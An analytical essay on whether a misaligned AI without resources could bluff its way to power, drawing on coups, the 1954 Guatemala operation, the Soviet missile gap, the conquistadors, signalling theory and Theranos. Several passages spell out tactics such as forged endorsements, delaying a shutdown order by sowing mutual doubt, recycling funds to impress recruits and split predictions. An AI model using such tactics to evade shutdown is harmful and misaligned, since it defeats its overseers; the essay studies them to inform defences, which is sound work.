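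But ideology can also change what people want. If the loyal colonel in the earlier example thinks that life under the junta would be worse than a split army, the payoff of 1 becomes negative, and the colonel won't join, whatever the other officers seem likely to do. Sutton identifies the same weak point in the theory, which assumes that both factions care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and political beliefs.

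Orbach also argues that rebels in a modern country can no longer control enough channels to make one broadcast decisive, and Luttwak agrees that seizing "the radio station" now gains them little. Orbach expects both sides to claim victory at once, each trying to make the other's news look fake. Singh was less sure how much difference social media had made, saying in 2016 that Twitter spreads information well but privately, whereas a broadcast reaches many people together and creates common knowledge.

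Coup success rates and death tolls also cannot show how often a bluff was self-fulfilling. Coups cause few deaths, which Singh attributes to officers refusing to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. But officers would give up just as quickly if the plotters really did have overwhelming support. Of the four cases described here, only Moscow was won by the side that overstated its strength, and even its claim may have been partly accurate. The cases make premise 1 quite believable, but they do not show how often bluffs succeed.

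### An AI without troops or rank

Every plotter in these cases began with something a weak AI lacks. The Turkish plotters had jets, tanks and army commissions, and still lost. Officers outside the political elite succeeded in 29 per cent of their attempts, and they at least had military careers and often soldiers to command. An AI with neither would presumably do worse, unless it first recruited a senior person to speak for it. That person's public backing would be real, even if the AI's other supporters did not exist.

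Coups also force people to choose quickly. A colonel who receives contradictory orders at midnight has to obey one of them, and may be purged if he chooses the wrong side, a danger central to Capozza's model. A fund manager who receives a message from an AI can wait a week and make enquiries, and may lose nothing by ignoring any deadline the AI sets. Officers also fear having to shoot at their own colleagues, which gives them a strong reason to join a side they dislike. Most of the AI's targets would not have that fear. And because nobody has seen an AI take power, the targets would have less idea of what others will do than people who have seen several coups.

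The events in Moscow are the closest parallel to the AI case. A shutdown order, like an order to storm a parliament, has to pass through people who may wonder whether the others will carry it out. An AI that made them doubt one another might delay the order without recruiting anyone. It could also send each of them a different message at the same moment, which no group of plotters could do by hand, though the recipients could compare their messages.

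The defenders in Berlin, Tokyo and Ankara each had someone whose word settled the matter once people heard it. A company or a ministry may have nobody like that, or may be slow to agree on who should speak. But the claims in all four cases only had to last four days at most, and an AI that needs money and machines would probably have to keep its story going longer. It would be more like outsiders with little force of their own, such as the small rebel army in Guatemala in 1954, whose radio station exaggerated the army's strength.

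## Weak outsiders who appeared strong

The rebels who invaded Guatemala in June 1954 had little force and no allies in office, which is roughly where a misaligned AI would start. But they had the support of the United States, and an AI might have no such supporter. Backing here means real power behind a bluff, whether it belongs to the bluffer or to someone thought to support the bluffer. An AI has backing if it can really shut down a hospital's computers or if a government is secretly protecting it, but not if it is running alone on a rented server and has invented a thousand supporters. A bluff with backing may succeed because of the backing, so the most relevant cases for a weak AI are those without any.

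### Guatemala, 1954

Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, had angered large landowners and the American United Fruit Company with a land reform that began in 1952. The Eisenhower administration saw his government as a foothold for communism. The CIA therefore armed a force of about 480 men in Honduras under Carlos Castillo Armas, a Guatemalan colonel, and they crossed into Guatemala on 18 June 1954.

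The CIA designed the invasion to look much larger than it was. It split the men into four groups and planned five separate crossings to suggest an attack along a broad front. A radio station posing as the voice of the rebellion broadcast reports of battles and, later, of rebel columns closing in on the capital. Cargo planes dropped crates of weapons over the countryside to make the army think that hidden sympathisers, who did not exist, were waiting to rise.

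The invasion itself went badly. Police in El Salvador arrested one of the four groups before it reached Guatemala. At the small town of Gualán, 30 soldiers held off 122 rebels for a day and a half and then drove them away. Policemen and hastily armed dock workers defeated the largest group at Puerto Barrios, and Castillo Armas lost almost half his army there. By 20 June, CIA officers in the capital were reporting that the government had begun to regain confidence and that people there considered the uprising a farce.

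Castillo Armas did attract recruits by appearing to be winning, but only where nobody was fighting him. His forces around two towns near the border grew to about 1,200. Near Zacapa, where regular troops threatened the rebels, his force shrank from 180 men to 30 in six days.

Árbenz nevertheless resigned on the evening of 27 June, because his army had refused to fight. According to Stephen Streeter's review of the historical debate for History Cooperative, the army refused mainly because many officers were tired of the conflict that the land reform had caused and feared that beating the rebels would bring a much larger American intervention. Nicholas Cullather, the historian the CIA hired to write its official account, also attributes Árbenz's fall to the army's disloyalty rather than to the broadcasts or the air raids.

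Árbenz and his army chief knew how weak the rebels were. They let the rebels advance inland so that the army could defeat them without giving the United States an excuse to land marines. But when Árbenz sent a trusted officer to the front at Zacapa, the officer returned with an ultimatum from the commanders there that they would march on the capital if Árbenz didn't resign. They believed the Americans were threatening Guatemala because of him. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) quotes the historian Douglas Kraft, who thinks Árbenz then lost what loyalty remained by ordering the army to arm peasants and workers.

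Documents from the time support the view that the Guatemalan officers feared the United States rather than Castillo Armas. In a memo of 1 June, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, Guatemala, 1952-1954*, a CIA officer who was trying to recruit Guatemalan commanders called the threat of American intervention the "sole lever" that might move those who detested Castillo Armas. His involvement was likely to make them defend the government more firmly. The CIA officer wanted to offer them an easy way out, which was to prevent an American intervention by overthrowing Árbenz themselves. A week later, the same officer cabled that the high command could not be swayed for the time being. Árbenz was arresting his opponents, and his government was convinced that the United States had given up on acting alone.

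When the CIA asked one potential recruit on 15 June to lead a coup, he replied that the army would first need "a spectacle of force" and suggested that planes bomb the infield of the capital's racecourse. The CIA was reluctant because few governments in the region could mount a bombing raid, so the display would show who was behind it. Rebel planes hit a fortress in the city ten days later, but he still waited. The bluff never won him over while its outcome was in doubt.

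From late May, the US Navy also showed American power by stopping and searching ships bound for Guatemala, including British and French freighters. It is much less clear whether Eisenhower would have sent marines after a rebel defeat. On 23 June he agreed to send two more planes, after the head of the CIA put the rebels' chances at about zero without them and about 20 per cent with them. The Americans may have been bluffing about their intentions, but their military power was real, and the officers had no safe way to find out whether they would use it.

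In the game of regime change, this fear affects how strong the officers think the government is, as well as what they expect each other to do. If they thought the United States would remove Árbenz even after they had beaten the rebels, they expected the government to fall whatever they did. For them its strength, θ, would be 0 or lower, and each officer would have had reason to desert even if the others stayed loyal. Guatemala is therefore weaker evidence for premise 1 than Moscow in 1991.

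The resignation did not put Castillo Armas in power either. The colonel who replaced Árbenz announced that the army would go on fighting the rebels, and the officers around him hoped to get rid of Castillo Armas. American officials made the colonel step aside, and four more juntas followed within eleven days, each more accommodating than the last. According to ADST, an association that gathers American diplomats' recollections, Castillo Armas became president on 7 July. He relied on American aid until one of his guards killed him in 1957. The faked army may have helped to remove a president, but its leader could not have taken or kept the office without his backers.

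Historians disagree about how much the operation mattered. Frederick Marks argued in 1990 that Castillo Armas had led a real popular revolt, and that others had exaggerated the CIA's part in it. Stephen Rabe replied that Marks relied too heavily on the colonel's supporters, and the CIA's files have since supported Rabe's view. Jim Handy has shown that some officers were already plotting against Árbenz in early 1954. Streeter concludes that the rebels would not have won without the CIA, but that Árbenz would probably have fallen anyway.

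The CIA misunderstood its own success. It did not question the captured Guatemalan officers about the government's last days, and a story spread inside the agency that radio propaganda and air attacks had made Árbenz lose his nerve. When Eisenhower asked how many men Castillo Armas had lost, a briefer told him one, though the agency's files recorded at least 43.

In April 1961, many of the same people tried a similar plan against Fidel Castro at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, with a radio station, a small air force and an army of exiles, but it failed. Che Guevara had watched Árbenz fall, and according to EBSCO's article on the Guatemalan coup, he and Castro had since replaced Cuba's old army with a loyal one, so the landing did not set off a coup. The Cuban exiles had the same powerful backer as Castillo Armas, but they did not face an undecided army that this backer could frighten.

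### Khrushchev's missiles

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union, though hardly a weak outsider, was well behind the United States in nuclear strength and tried to hide this. In August 1957 its news agency, TASS, announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile. According to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of missiles that could reach "any part of the globe", and Moscow claimed in November 1958 to have begun producing them in series. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

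The claim was partly true, since the test was real. Within weeks of announcing it, the Soviet Union also launched the first two artificial satellites, Sputnik I and II, which it could not have faked because other countries could track them. The satellites showed that the country had a powerful rocket, but they were very little evidence of how many missiles it had ready to fire. Even so, they made a false claim about numbers easier to believe. An AI could do something similar by breaking into one power station and claiming to control fifty.

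The United States struggled to check the number. Bird (2013) explains in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA publication, that the agency had few well-placed human sources inside the Soviet Union. According to Weapons and Warfare, an American commission set up in 1953 found that the best available information on Soviet production and bases came from German maps made in the Second World War, which covered only the land west of the Urals. Analysts also interpreted the same evidence differently. The Air Force concluded from one development in the Soviet test programme that full production had started, but the CIA correctly did not.

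The truth came out slowly. The first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, narrowed the range of plausible estimates. Eisenhower dismissed the missile gap in his last State of the Union message, in January 1961. More satellite photographs followed that summer, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, supplied documents on the missile programme's difficulties. But according to Weapons and Warfare, this material had little immediate effect on official estimates, because it clashed so badly with what people expected and nobody was sure Penkovsky was reliable. A history by the CIA (1975) dates the end of the uncertainty to late 1961, a little over four years after the TASS announcement.

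The Soviet Union could keep up its bluff for four years, far longer than the coup bluffs lasted, because it controlled an enormous territory and kept foreigners out of most of it. A weak AI would not own the buildings that house its servers, and the companies that rent them out would have some record of what it used. It could keep people from checking on invented allies only by claiming that they were secret or too far away to visit.

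Some Americans also had reasons to repeat the Soviet claim. JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* describes how John F. Kennedy raised the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and again when he ran for president. The historian Dwayne Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, points out that Air Force generals could argue for the worst case while the uncertainty lasted, and that Kennedy could legitimately take their side. A security agency that wanted a larger budget might similarly exaggerate an AI's strength. But it would want the money to fight the AI, so the exaggeration would support the AI's bluff while also putting the AI in serious danger.

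Khrushchev's gains are hard to measure. The official American estimate of June 1961 was still cautious at the height of the Berlin crisis, so the bluff may have strengthened his position there for a time. But Western troops stayed in West Berlin, and Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, enlarged the American missile force. People who believed the claim did not join the Soviet Union but were frightened into spending more on defeating it. That reaction is the main danger for an AI between premise 2 (that people believe it is winning) and premise 3 (that they then join it).

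Believing the missile claim also couldn't make it true, because the Americans who believed it did not supply any missiles. An official who believes an AI's claim to have forty allies, however, might become an ally. The missile case therefore helps us judge how long a bluff can last when it is hard to check, but not whether belief can make a bluff true.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Among writers on AI, the best-known historical argument about weak outsiders is Kokotajlo's essay on the conquistadors. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and in a little over two years he helped destroy the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, the essay's third example, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually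 with about a thousand European soldiers.

Kokotajlo argues that the invaders' technology was better, but not overwhelmingly so. Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did in several battles. Kokotajlo also doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses, noting that he is not a historian, that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic skill the invaders had gained from earlier conquests. An AI with a modest lead in such skill might likewise do much better than its resources would lead people to expect.

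Most of the Spaniards' power came from local allies. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. This looks a lot like the self-fulfilling bluff, so it matters whether the allies joined because the Spaniards had deceived them about who would win.

For the most part, the Spanish conquistadors don't seem to have appeared strong. In Kokotajlo's account, Cortés launched the general uprising with the city of Tlaxcala just after the Aztecs had driven him out of their capital with heavy losses, so he could hardly have looked like a certain winner. The Tlaxcalans had already been thinking about rebelling, and Spanish soldiers were useful to them. Other cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs or tried to remain neutral, and some joined Cortés and later left. Kokotajlo also casts doubt on the familiar story that local people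 took the Spaniards for gods. He reports that the Incas soon concluded they were men and that, according to most modern historians, few Aztecs took the idea seriously.

The Spaniards deceived people in other ways. Pizarro got close to the Inca emperor by promising that he came in peace, with gifts and useful information, and then ambushed him. The lie only had to last until they met, because Pizarro then had a real hostage and could give orders through him for months. Pizarro and Cortés also both benefited from claiming to represent a great state, which Kokotajlo thinks may have been crucial in getting them heard at first. Cortés's claim was shaky. His expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him. He defeated it in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his army.

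The Spaniards' military advantage, by contrast, was real. Steel armour, horses and guns won battles against much larger forces, and anyone who doubted the Spaniards' strength could watch them fight. They also had a real country behind them, which sent a few reinforcements. The allies misjudged how the Spaniards would behave after victory. The Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region, and by then the allies could not undo it. An AI's recruits might make the same mistake even if the AI had told them the truth about its strength.

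Critics of the essay emphasised disease. Smallpox killed people on every side of the war in Mexico, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this criticism and limited the conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Afonso's victories give some support for withdrawing it, since they involved neither plague nor civil war. But he captured ports, which are much smaller than empires. The conquest of a whole empire is closer to what people fear from AI, and both examples of it come from societies already in serious trouble.

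Another reply is that the Aztec and Inca empires were fairly new and widely hated, so their subjects used the invaders against old enemies. On this view, asking how 168 men conquered Peru is slightly misleading, because much of Peru was fighting itself. Kokotajlo could answer that an AI would also look for existing quarrels, and that the invaders ended up in power whatever their allies had intended. That seems a fair answer about takeover in general, but it does little to show that bluffing works, because people with a grievance may join a partner they know is weak.

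### Bluffs without backing

No one in these cases gained lasting power by bluffing alone. Castillo Armas had the support of the United States, Khrushchev had nuclear weapons and working rockets, and the conquistadors had an army that could win battles. Among the bluffs kept up for years, Khrushchev's was the most exaggerated, and he gained the least of anyone in these cases.

Three cases cannot establish that weak outsiders never bluff their way to real power, and the historical record is skewed in two directions. Bluffers who succeed become famous, as do those backed by large armies or governments. A man with no money who tells a garrison that the country has already joined him usually ends up in a cell, and few people write about him. This makes bluffs look more effective than they are. But a bluff that worked perfectly would leave its author with real supporters and a reason to hide how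 he won them, so historians might record it as ordinary popularity. The CIA kept its own history of the Guatemalan operation secret until 1997, although that bluff had produced thousands of pages of records.

Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that his essay picks only successes. He replies that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe in one short period can't be a coincidence, and that there were few failed attempts to count against them, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But he found Afonso by looking for a third example to go with Cortés and Pizarro, and a search for successful conquerors misses those who failed. The Spaniards had much more trouble with the Maya, whose many small states gave them no single emperor to capture, and the Portuguese achieved nothing comparable in China or Japan. With these cases included, the record still shows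 that small forces sometimes win astonishing victories, but less reliably than the essay's three stories suggest.

A weak AI might claim that a powerful state secretly supports it. Guatemala shows why some people might believe this even if the state denied it. American officials covered up their part in the invasion and described Árbenz's fall as a popular uprising. Streeter's review finds that this account succeeded in the United States but failed badly in Latin America. People who already distrusted a government might also disbelieve its truthful denial that it was backing an AI, because a secret sponsor would say the same. But the Guatemalan officers had physical evidence as well as rumour, since American warships were stopping freighters off their coast. An AI that had invented its sponsor could not produce such evidence, and the supposed sponsor could back up its denial, for example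 by arresting the AI's helpers or seizing its servers.

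## Cheap and costly signals of power

An AI that invents a powerful sponsor cannot send warships to prove that the sponsor exists. Sceptics can generalise this into an argument against premise 2, that an AI can easily make the people who matter believe it is winning. Sensible people learn nothing about an AI's strength from a claim that weak AIs can make as easily as strong ones, and a weak AI can't bluff with a claim that only strong AIs can make.

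### What words alone can prove

A cheap claim is a statement or display that a weak claimant can make as easily as a strong one. Economists call the purest kind cheap talk. Such messages do not directly change anyone's payoff, as Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) explain in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of laboratory experiments. They therefore matter only if the listener acts on them.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding paper on strategic communication, models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and a receiver whose action then affects them both. In the model, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies.

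Suppose an AI's strength is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and an official wants to give it exactly as much help as its strength warrants. The AI wants 0.1 more than that. It cannot credibly report an exact figure, because the official would expect it to exaggerate, but it can credibly report whether its strength is above or below 0.3. The official then gives 0.15 after a low report and 0.65 after a high one, the midpoints of the two ranges. An AI with a strength of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between these amounts, so it has no preference between the reports. Weaker AIs prefer the low report and stronger ones prefer the high one, so both reports are honest. If the AI wanted 0.25 more than its strength warranted, even this rough report would not be credible, and the official should ignore it.

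A bluffing AI wants people to think it is winning however weak it is, so it would copy any statement that strong AIs used to gain support. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk describes two extremes. If the sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, messages are no more useful to either side than babbling.

People who haven't yet taken a side share more interests with each other than with the AI. In the earlier example, the officials would all do best if none of them joined, so an official who has not joined has little reason to lie about it to another. A free telephone call between two officials can therefore be more informative than a hundred letters from the AI, provided each knows who is on the line. An AI that can imitate their voices or write from their accounts could take this advantage away.

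In the opposite case from cheap talk, claimants can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two cases as ends of a continuum, with costly lies in between. When claimants can't lie, their silence is informative. If an AI could let a visitor inspect its bank account but refuses, the visitor has reason to think there is little in it. The AI might say it has to protect its secret allies, as a strong AI might, but this excuse is itself cheap talk.

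### When a signal separates strong from weak

In the 1970s, Michael Spence explained how a costly act can prove something that words alone cannot. In his best-known example, employers can infer from a qualification that an applicant is able, because less able applicants would find it too hard to earn. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) quotes Spence's general definition, in which the cost of the signal varies with the quality of what the seller offers and does not depend on how the buyer responds.

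A signal can separate strong claimants from weak ones only if it costs the strong less than being believed is worth and costs the weak more than that. Suppose being believed is worth 10, and a display costs a strong AI 2 and a weak AI 12. A strong AI gains 8 by making the display. A weak AI would lose 2, so it does not try, and anyone who sees the display can conclude that the AI is strong.

Now suppose that better forgery tools cut the weak AI's cost to 3. It gains 7 by making the display, so weak and strong AIs both make it. Seeing the display should then not change observers' beliefs, and they should demand another one that still costs a weak AI more than 10. The strong AI has to keep making the old display as well if people would take its absence as a sign of weakness.

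Real displays seldom separate strong AIs from weak ones so neatly. Suppose one AI in ten is strong, all the strong ones make a display, and a fifth of the weak ones fake it. Out of 100 AIs, 10 strong and 18 weak ones make the display, so an AI that makes it has about a 36 per cent chance of being strong. If a second display is equally hard to fake, and being able to fake the first doesn't help an AI fake the second, an AI that makes both has about a 74 per cent chance of being strong. But if the same AIs can fake both, the second display adds no evidence. An AI that can forge letters can probably forge bank records too, so a large collection of such documents is not much better evidence than a small one.

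The value of being believed is also unlikely to stay at 10 in a self-fulfilling bluff, because belief brings the AI real money and allies. If being believed is worth 20, a weak AI gains 8 from a display that costs it 12, so the display no longer distinguishes weak AIs from strong ones. Observers therefore need costlier signals when an AI stands to gain more. An AI that expects its developer to delete it next week may also spend its last few thousand dollars freely, since it will have no other use for them, but it still can't make a display that costs more than it has.

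Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for political leaders to make a threat or promise believable. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as moving troops, or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but Fearon admits that this reasoning does not seem to hold in every real case and calls this a puzzle.

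Sinking costs would be more useful to an AI than tying its hands. A large payment shows that it had the money, whatever its intentions. Tying its hands is harder because a weak AI has no voters to punish it, and it may be able to drop one name and start again under another. It could do so by leaving a deposit with a trusted third party, who would give the money to the fund manager if the AI's allies turned out not to exist. An AI with real allies could accept those terms at little risk, so a refusal would be evidence of a bluff.

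Quek adds two kinds of cost. Instalment costs are fixed future costs, such as the upkeep of a military base. Reducible costs are upfront costs that the signaller can offset later by carrying out the threat or promise. In experiments on all four kinds, sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs made a signal more credible than a free one only when the cost was high. Reducible costs did so even when they were low. Quek's subject is international politics, so the results are at best a rough guide to how people would judge an AI, but they suggest that a signal with a small cost might persuade people no better than words.

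### Which displays an AI can fake

Forgers could fake letters and governments could hire crowds long before AI, but AI has made it much cheaper to produce such displays in quantity and tailor each one to its audience. A single system could write forty different but consistent sets of letters, then answer questions as each invented ally. The table sorts the displays by how easily an AI with a few thousand dollars could fake them.

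| Display | Can a weak AI fake it cheaply? | What a genuine one would prove |
|---|---|---|
| A crowd of supporters online | Yes | Many people say they support the AI |
| A written endorsement | Yes, until someone asks the endorser | One person has taken its side |
| A bank record or contract | Yes, unless the reader gets it from the bank or the other party | The AI had the money or the deal on that date |
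| A recorded video | Yes, in many cases | The person in it said those words |
| A large transfer of money | No | The AI could spend that much |
| Control of many computers | Only for a short time, by renting them | It could pay for them or had taken them over |
| A hard task that the observer chooses | No | It can do that task |
| A well-known official who appears in person | No | One official will risk being seen with it |

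A live video call is easier to fake than a meeting in person but harder to fake than a recording, since the AI has to respond at once to whatever the other person asks. Faking a call would be easier for a better system, so an official who relies on video calls would have to keep reconsidering how much they prove. A crowd in a public square is harder to fake than one online, since somebody has to persuade or pay each person to stand there.

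The costly displays can also mislead people, because each proves something narrower than "this AI is winning". Suppose a computer rents for $3 an hour. An AI with $3,000 can rent a thousand of them for an hour and let the operations chief watch them work. If the chief asks to see them still running a month later, keeping them all that time costs about $2.2 million. These are Quek's instalment costs, and a weak AI can't keep paying them.

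An AI could use the same money to impress several people. It might borrow $100,000 from its first recruit, show it to the second as proof of wealth, and use the second recruit's contribution to impress the third. Each transfer is real, but the recruits are all seeing the same small fortune. A transfer is better evidence of the AI's wealth if the recipient can keep the money than if they have to send it back.

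Completing a task is good evidence of an AI's power only when the observer chose the task. Suppose an AI tells twenty of its forty contacts that it will delay a parliamentary vote this week, and tells the other twenty that it will make sure the vote goes ahead. Whatever happens, twenty people will think it succeeded. If it divides those twenty in the same way over a second event, and the remaining ten over a third, five people will have seen three apparent successes from an AI that influenced nothing. They could discover this by comparing their messages with those sent to the other thirty-five, or they could test the AI by asking it to do something it had not offered to do.

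### A real ally won by a fake

Suppose the deputy minister believes the forged letters and appears beside the AI's representative at a meeting. The deputy minister is risking a career and perhaps prison, so the appearance is a costly signal to everyone else in the room. The AI has used a cheap signal, the forged letters, to obtain a costly one that it could not have produced itself, because the deputy minister takes the risk. This is a gap in the sceptics' argument, which assumes that claimants must produce their own costly signals.

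How much others should learn from the minister's choice depends on what the minister knew. In *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin model an officer who may try to depose a ruler, and citizens who then decide whether to protest in the ruler's favour. The attempt changes the citizens' opinion of the ruler only if the officer knows more about the ruler than they do. In that case, it is evidence that the ruler is bad, which makes citizens less willing to protest. The officer can exploit this by sometimes deposing a good ruler too.

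A deputy minister who relied on the AI's letters, like the officer, knows no more than anyone else, so the next official should not conclude from the minister's appearance that the other thirty-nine allies exist. But the official may assume that a deputy minister would have checked, and the minister has an obvious reason not to admit that they didn't. The AI has also gained real power, because the minister can delay a shutdown order regardless of how the AI recruited them.

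An AI can also choose which results to show. If each official has a 5 per cent chance of falling for the forged letters, an AI that writes to forty has about an 87 per cent chance of winning over at least one. It can then tell the next group about its successes and leave out the refusals. The people who fall for forged letters may be the least careful or the least important, and those who refuse may report it. Even so, the AI's claims can take little effort to make and need to fool only a few people whose support looks hard to win.

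### When people know they are being manipulated

Knowing about a forgery doesn't always protect people from it, though the sceptical argument also assumes that it does. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) adds government propaganda to the game of regime change and shows that it can help the government survive even though citizens understand that the government has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

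In the AI version, the AI takes the government's place, and the people who could shut it down together take the citizens' place. Each person decides whether to take part. Suppose, in a much simpler case than Edmond's, that success again brings each person 1 and failure takes away 3, so each needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that the shutdown will work. Everyone knows that 40 per cent of the AIs that look strong are too strong to stop and that the other 60 per cent are faking. Since nobody can tell them apart, nobody can be more than 60 per cent sure of success, so nobody takes part. A faking AI survives, even though everyone suspected it and they could have stopped it together.

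An engineer who finds proof that this AI is weak may still do nothing if the others haven't seen it, like the ten generals who each discovered the forged list. In an ordinary purchase, a buyer who sees through a seller's claim can walk away on their own.

Edmond's result depends on how people get their information. With a fixed number of sources, the government becomes harder to overthrow when each source is precise enough, because people then receive nearly the same message, and a small exaggeration in it can move almost everyone at once. Adding more sources that take effort to manipulate makes the government easier to overthrow, unless manipulating many takes little more effort than manipulating a few. An AI that writes its own forgeries may well be able to manipulate many sources with little extra effort, but not sources it cannot reach, such as a bank's own records or a conversation in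 a corridor.

*(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, a set of conference slides by Kyriazis and Lou (2025), narrows the conditions further. In their model, a regime can exaggerate its strength at a cost, and citizens see a noisy version of its report but not how much it exaggerated. In one version of the model, where each extra bit of exaggeration costs the same, regimes in a middle band of strength all send the same report. Weaker regimes would have to exaggerate too much to send it, and stronger ones have no need to exaggerate. Citizens who see the report know it may come from any regime in the band.

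Kyriazis and Lou call the exaggeration effective only if it saves regimes that would otherwise have fallen. If even the first small exaggeration requires some sacrifice from the regime, the result depends on how much citizens lose by attacking. When they lose little, regimes exaggerate, but the same ones fall as would have fallen without it. When they lose a moderate amount, exaggeration saves some regimes. When they lose a lot, regimes don't exaggerate. If the first small exaggeration requires no sacrifice and larger ones require progressively more, exaggeration always saves some regimes.

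An AI's first forged letter takes almost no effort to write, which seems to fit the last condition. But any letter could lead to an investigation, and an AI that could lose everything that way takes a risk with its first lie. Officials who can report an AI anonymously and without risk are like citizens who lose little by attacking. In the model, the AI would keep bluffing these officials and gain nothing.

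This reply to the sceptics is weaker for an AI than for a government, for two reasons. First, a weak AI can pass as strong only if enough other AIs really are strong. If only 5 per cent of the AIs that look strong really are, people can be up to 95 per cent sure that a shutdown would work, so they have good reason to attempt it if they expect others to help. The bluff would therefore become more dangerous once some AIs had shown real power. Second, the models explain why people might fail to resist the AI, but it also needs their active help. For example, it needs the fund manager to send it money as well as not report it.

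### Defences that look like fear

Defenders of the existing order also send signals. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies a policymaker who can pay to make attacks more costly, as a central bank does when it raises interest rates to protect its currency. Only policymakers of intermediate strength have a reason to pay, because the weakest would gain too little by surviving and the strongest face attacks too small to worry about. A costly defence therefore shows speculators that the bank is of intermediate strength, and this may encourage them to attack.

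This changes the simple rule that only the strong send costly signals, and it means the same defence can succeed or fail depending on how people expect one another to react. Suppose attackers lose as much from a failed attack as they gain from a successful one. If people ignore the defence, the policymaker never pays for it, and every regime with a strength below 0.5 falls. If people stop attacking when they see a defence that costs 0.2, only regimes with a strength below 0.2 fall. A regime with a strength of 0.3 therefore falls in the first case and survives in the second. Angeletos and colleagues find that this can happen even when the defence wastes the policymaker's money without affecting the attackers' payoffs.

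A costly display by an AI is also ambiguous, because people who haven't chosen a side might take heavy spending as proof of strength or as a sign that the AI badly needs their help. Its developer, in turn, risks seeming to confirm the AI's claim by taking emergency measures. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) gives the example of a heavy police presence that leads citizens to think their leader fears collapse. If a company suddenly doubled the guards at its data centres after an AI claimed to control them, its employees might likewise conclude that the company was afraid.

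In the 2006 model, this problem disappears if the policymaker has to commit to a defence before learning how strong the regime is, because the choice then reveals nothing about the regime's strength. A company could similarly schedule its shutdown drills a year ahead and hold them whether or not an AI had made a threat.

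## How investors, officials and officers check claims, and when they do not

The theory of signals describes what careful people should believe, so it protects people only if the powerful are careful in practice. Sceptics think they usually are, because someone who runs a fund, a ministry or a regiment hears from liars fairly often and has learned to do due diligence, which means checking a claim before risking money, reputation or safety on it.

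### Five ordinary checks

Suppose the AI writes to the fund manager, enclosing letters and naming thirty people who it says have already joined it, including the deputy minister. The manager first needs to know who really sent the letters. Calling a number printed on them might reach the AI, so the manager looks up the ministry's switchboard number independently and asks for the deputy minister.

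The manager can then ask other people on the list. If only three of the thirty have really joined, and the manager rings two people from the list at random, the chance that both have joined is below 1 per cent. But the manager has to choose whom to ring, because an AI that chose the references would offer the three who have.

Claims about assets need similar checks. The manager can insist that the bank confirm the AI's balance directly. Someone can visit the data centre and ask who owns and pays for the machines. The manager can also set a test, as the Guatemalan recruit did when he asked the CIA to bomb a racecourse.

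A manager who is satisfied by all this can still commit in stages, sending $25,000 first and sending more only if the AI keeps its promises. This limits each person's loss but protects the group less well. If all forty of the AI's contacts send $25,000 as a trial, the AI has a million dollars, and part of its claim has come true.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised a small machine that could run any blood test on a few drops from a fingertip. The machine never ran more than 12 kinds of test. Much of this account comes from the brief that the United States (2023) filed when Holmes appealed her fraud convictions. Prosecutors wrote it, so it shows her conduct in the worst light, but it relies on trial testimony and the company's messages. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in *USA v. Holmes* (2025).

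Several drug companies looked at Theranos's technology early and lost interest. Pfizer found a Theranos report "not believable" and told Holmes it had no foreseeable use for the device. Schering-Plough was dissatisfied with its report and found Holmes cagey, and Celgene preferred to stay with established methods. By 2009 Theranos was losing what little work it had from such companies.

In April 2010 Holmes sent the pharmacy chain Walgreens three "independent due diligence reports", supposedly from GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and Schering-Plough. Theranos had written all three. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added the drug companies' logos, and she had also strengthened the conclusions. Walgreens understood that Pfizer had written or approved the report bearing its logo, and later became a partner and an investor. A call to the right person at Pfizer would probably have revealed that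 the report came from Theranos.

No call stopped the reports, and Holmes was still sending them to investors in 2014. One investor, Daniel Mosley, described the supposed Pfizer study as the most extensive evidence that the technology was reliable. Holmes also told investors that the US military was using the device to treat soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq. General James Mattis, who oversaw American operations in the Middle East until March 2013 and then joined the Theranos board, testified that this had never happened. Investors who doubted the claim could have asked him.

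Some investors and business partners believed they had checked Theranos's claims, but the company controlled what they learned each time. In January 2014 PFM, a healthcare investment fund, sent Holmes two pages of questions about what the technology could do, and was told that it had no limitations. PFM's managing partner also had a test at Walgreens, where he gave blood from a vein instead of a fingertip. Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, assured him that Theranos's own device had still analysed it. In August 2013, Walgreens executives had watched a demonstration in which another company's machine secretly ran the tests.

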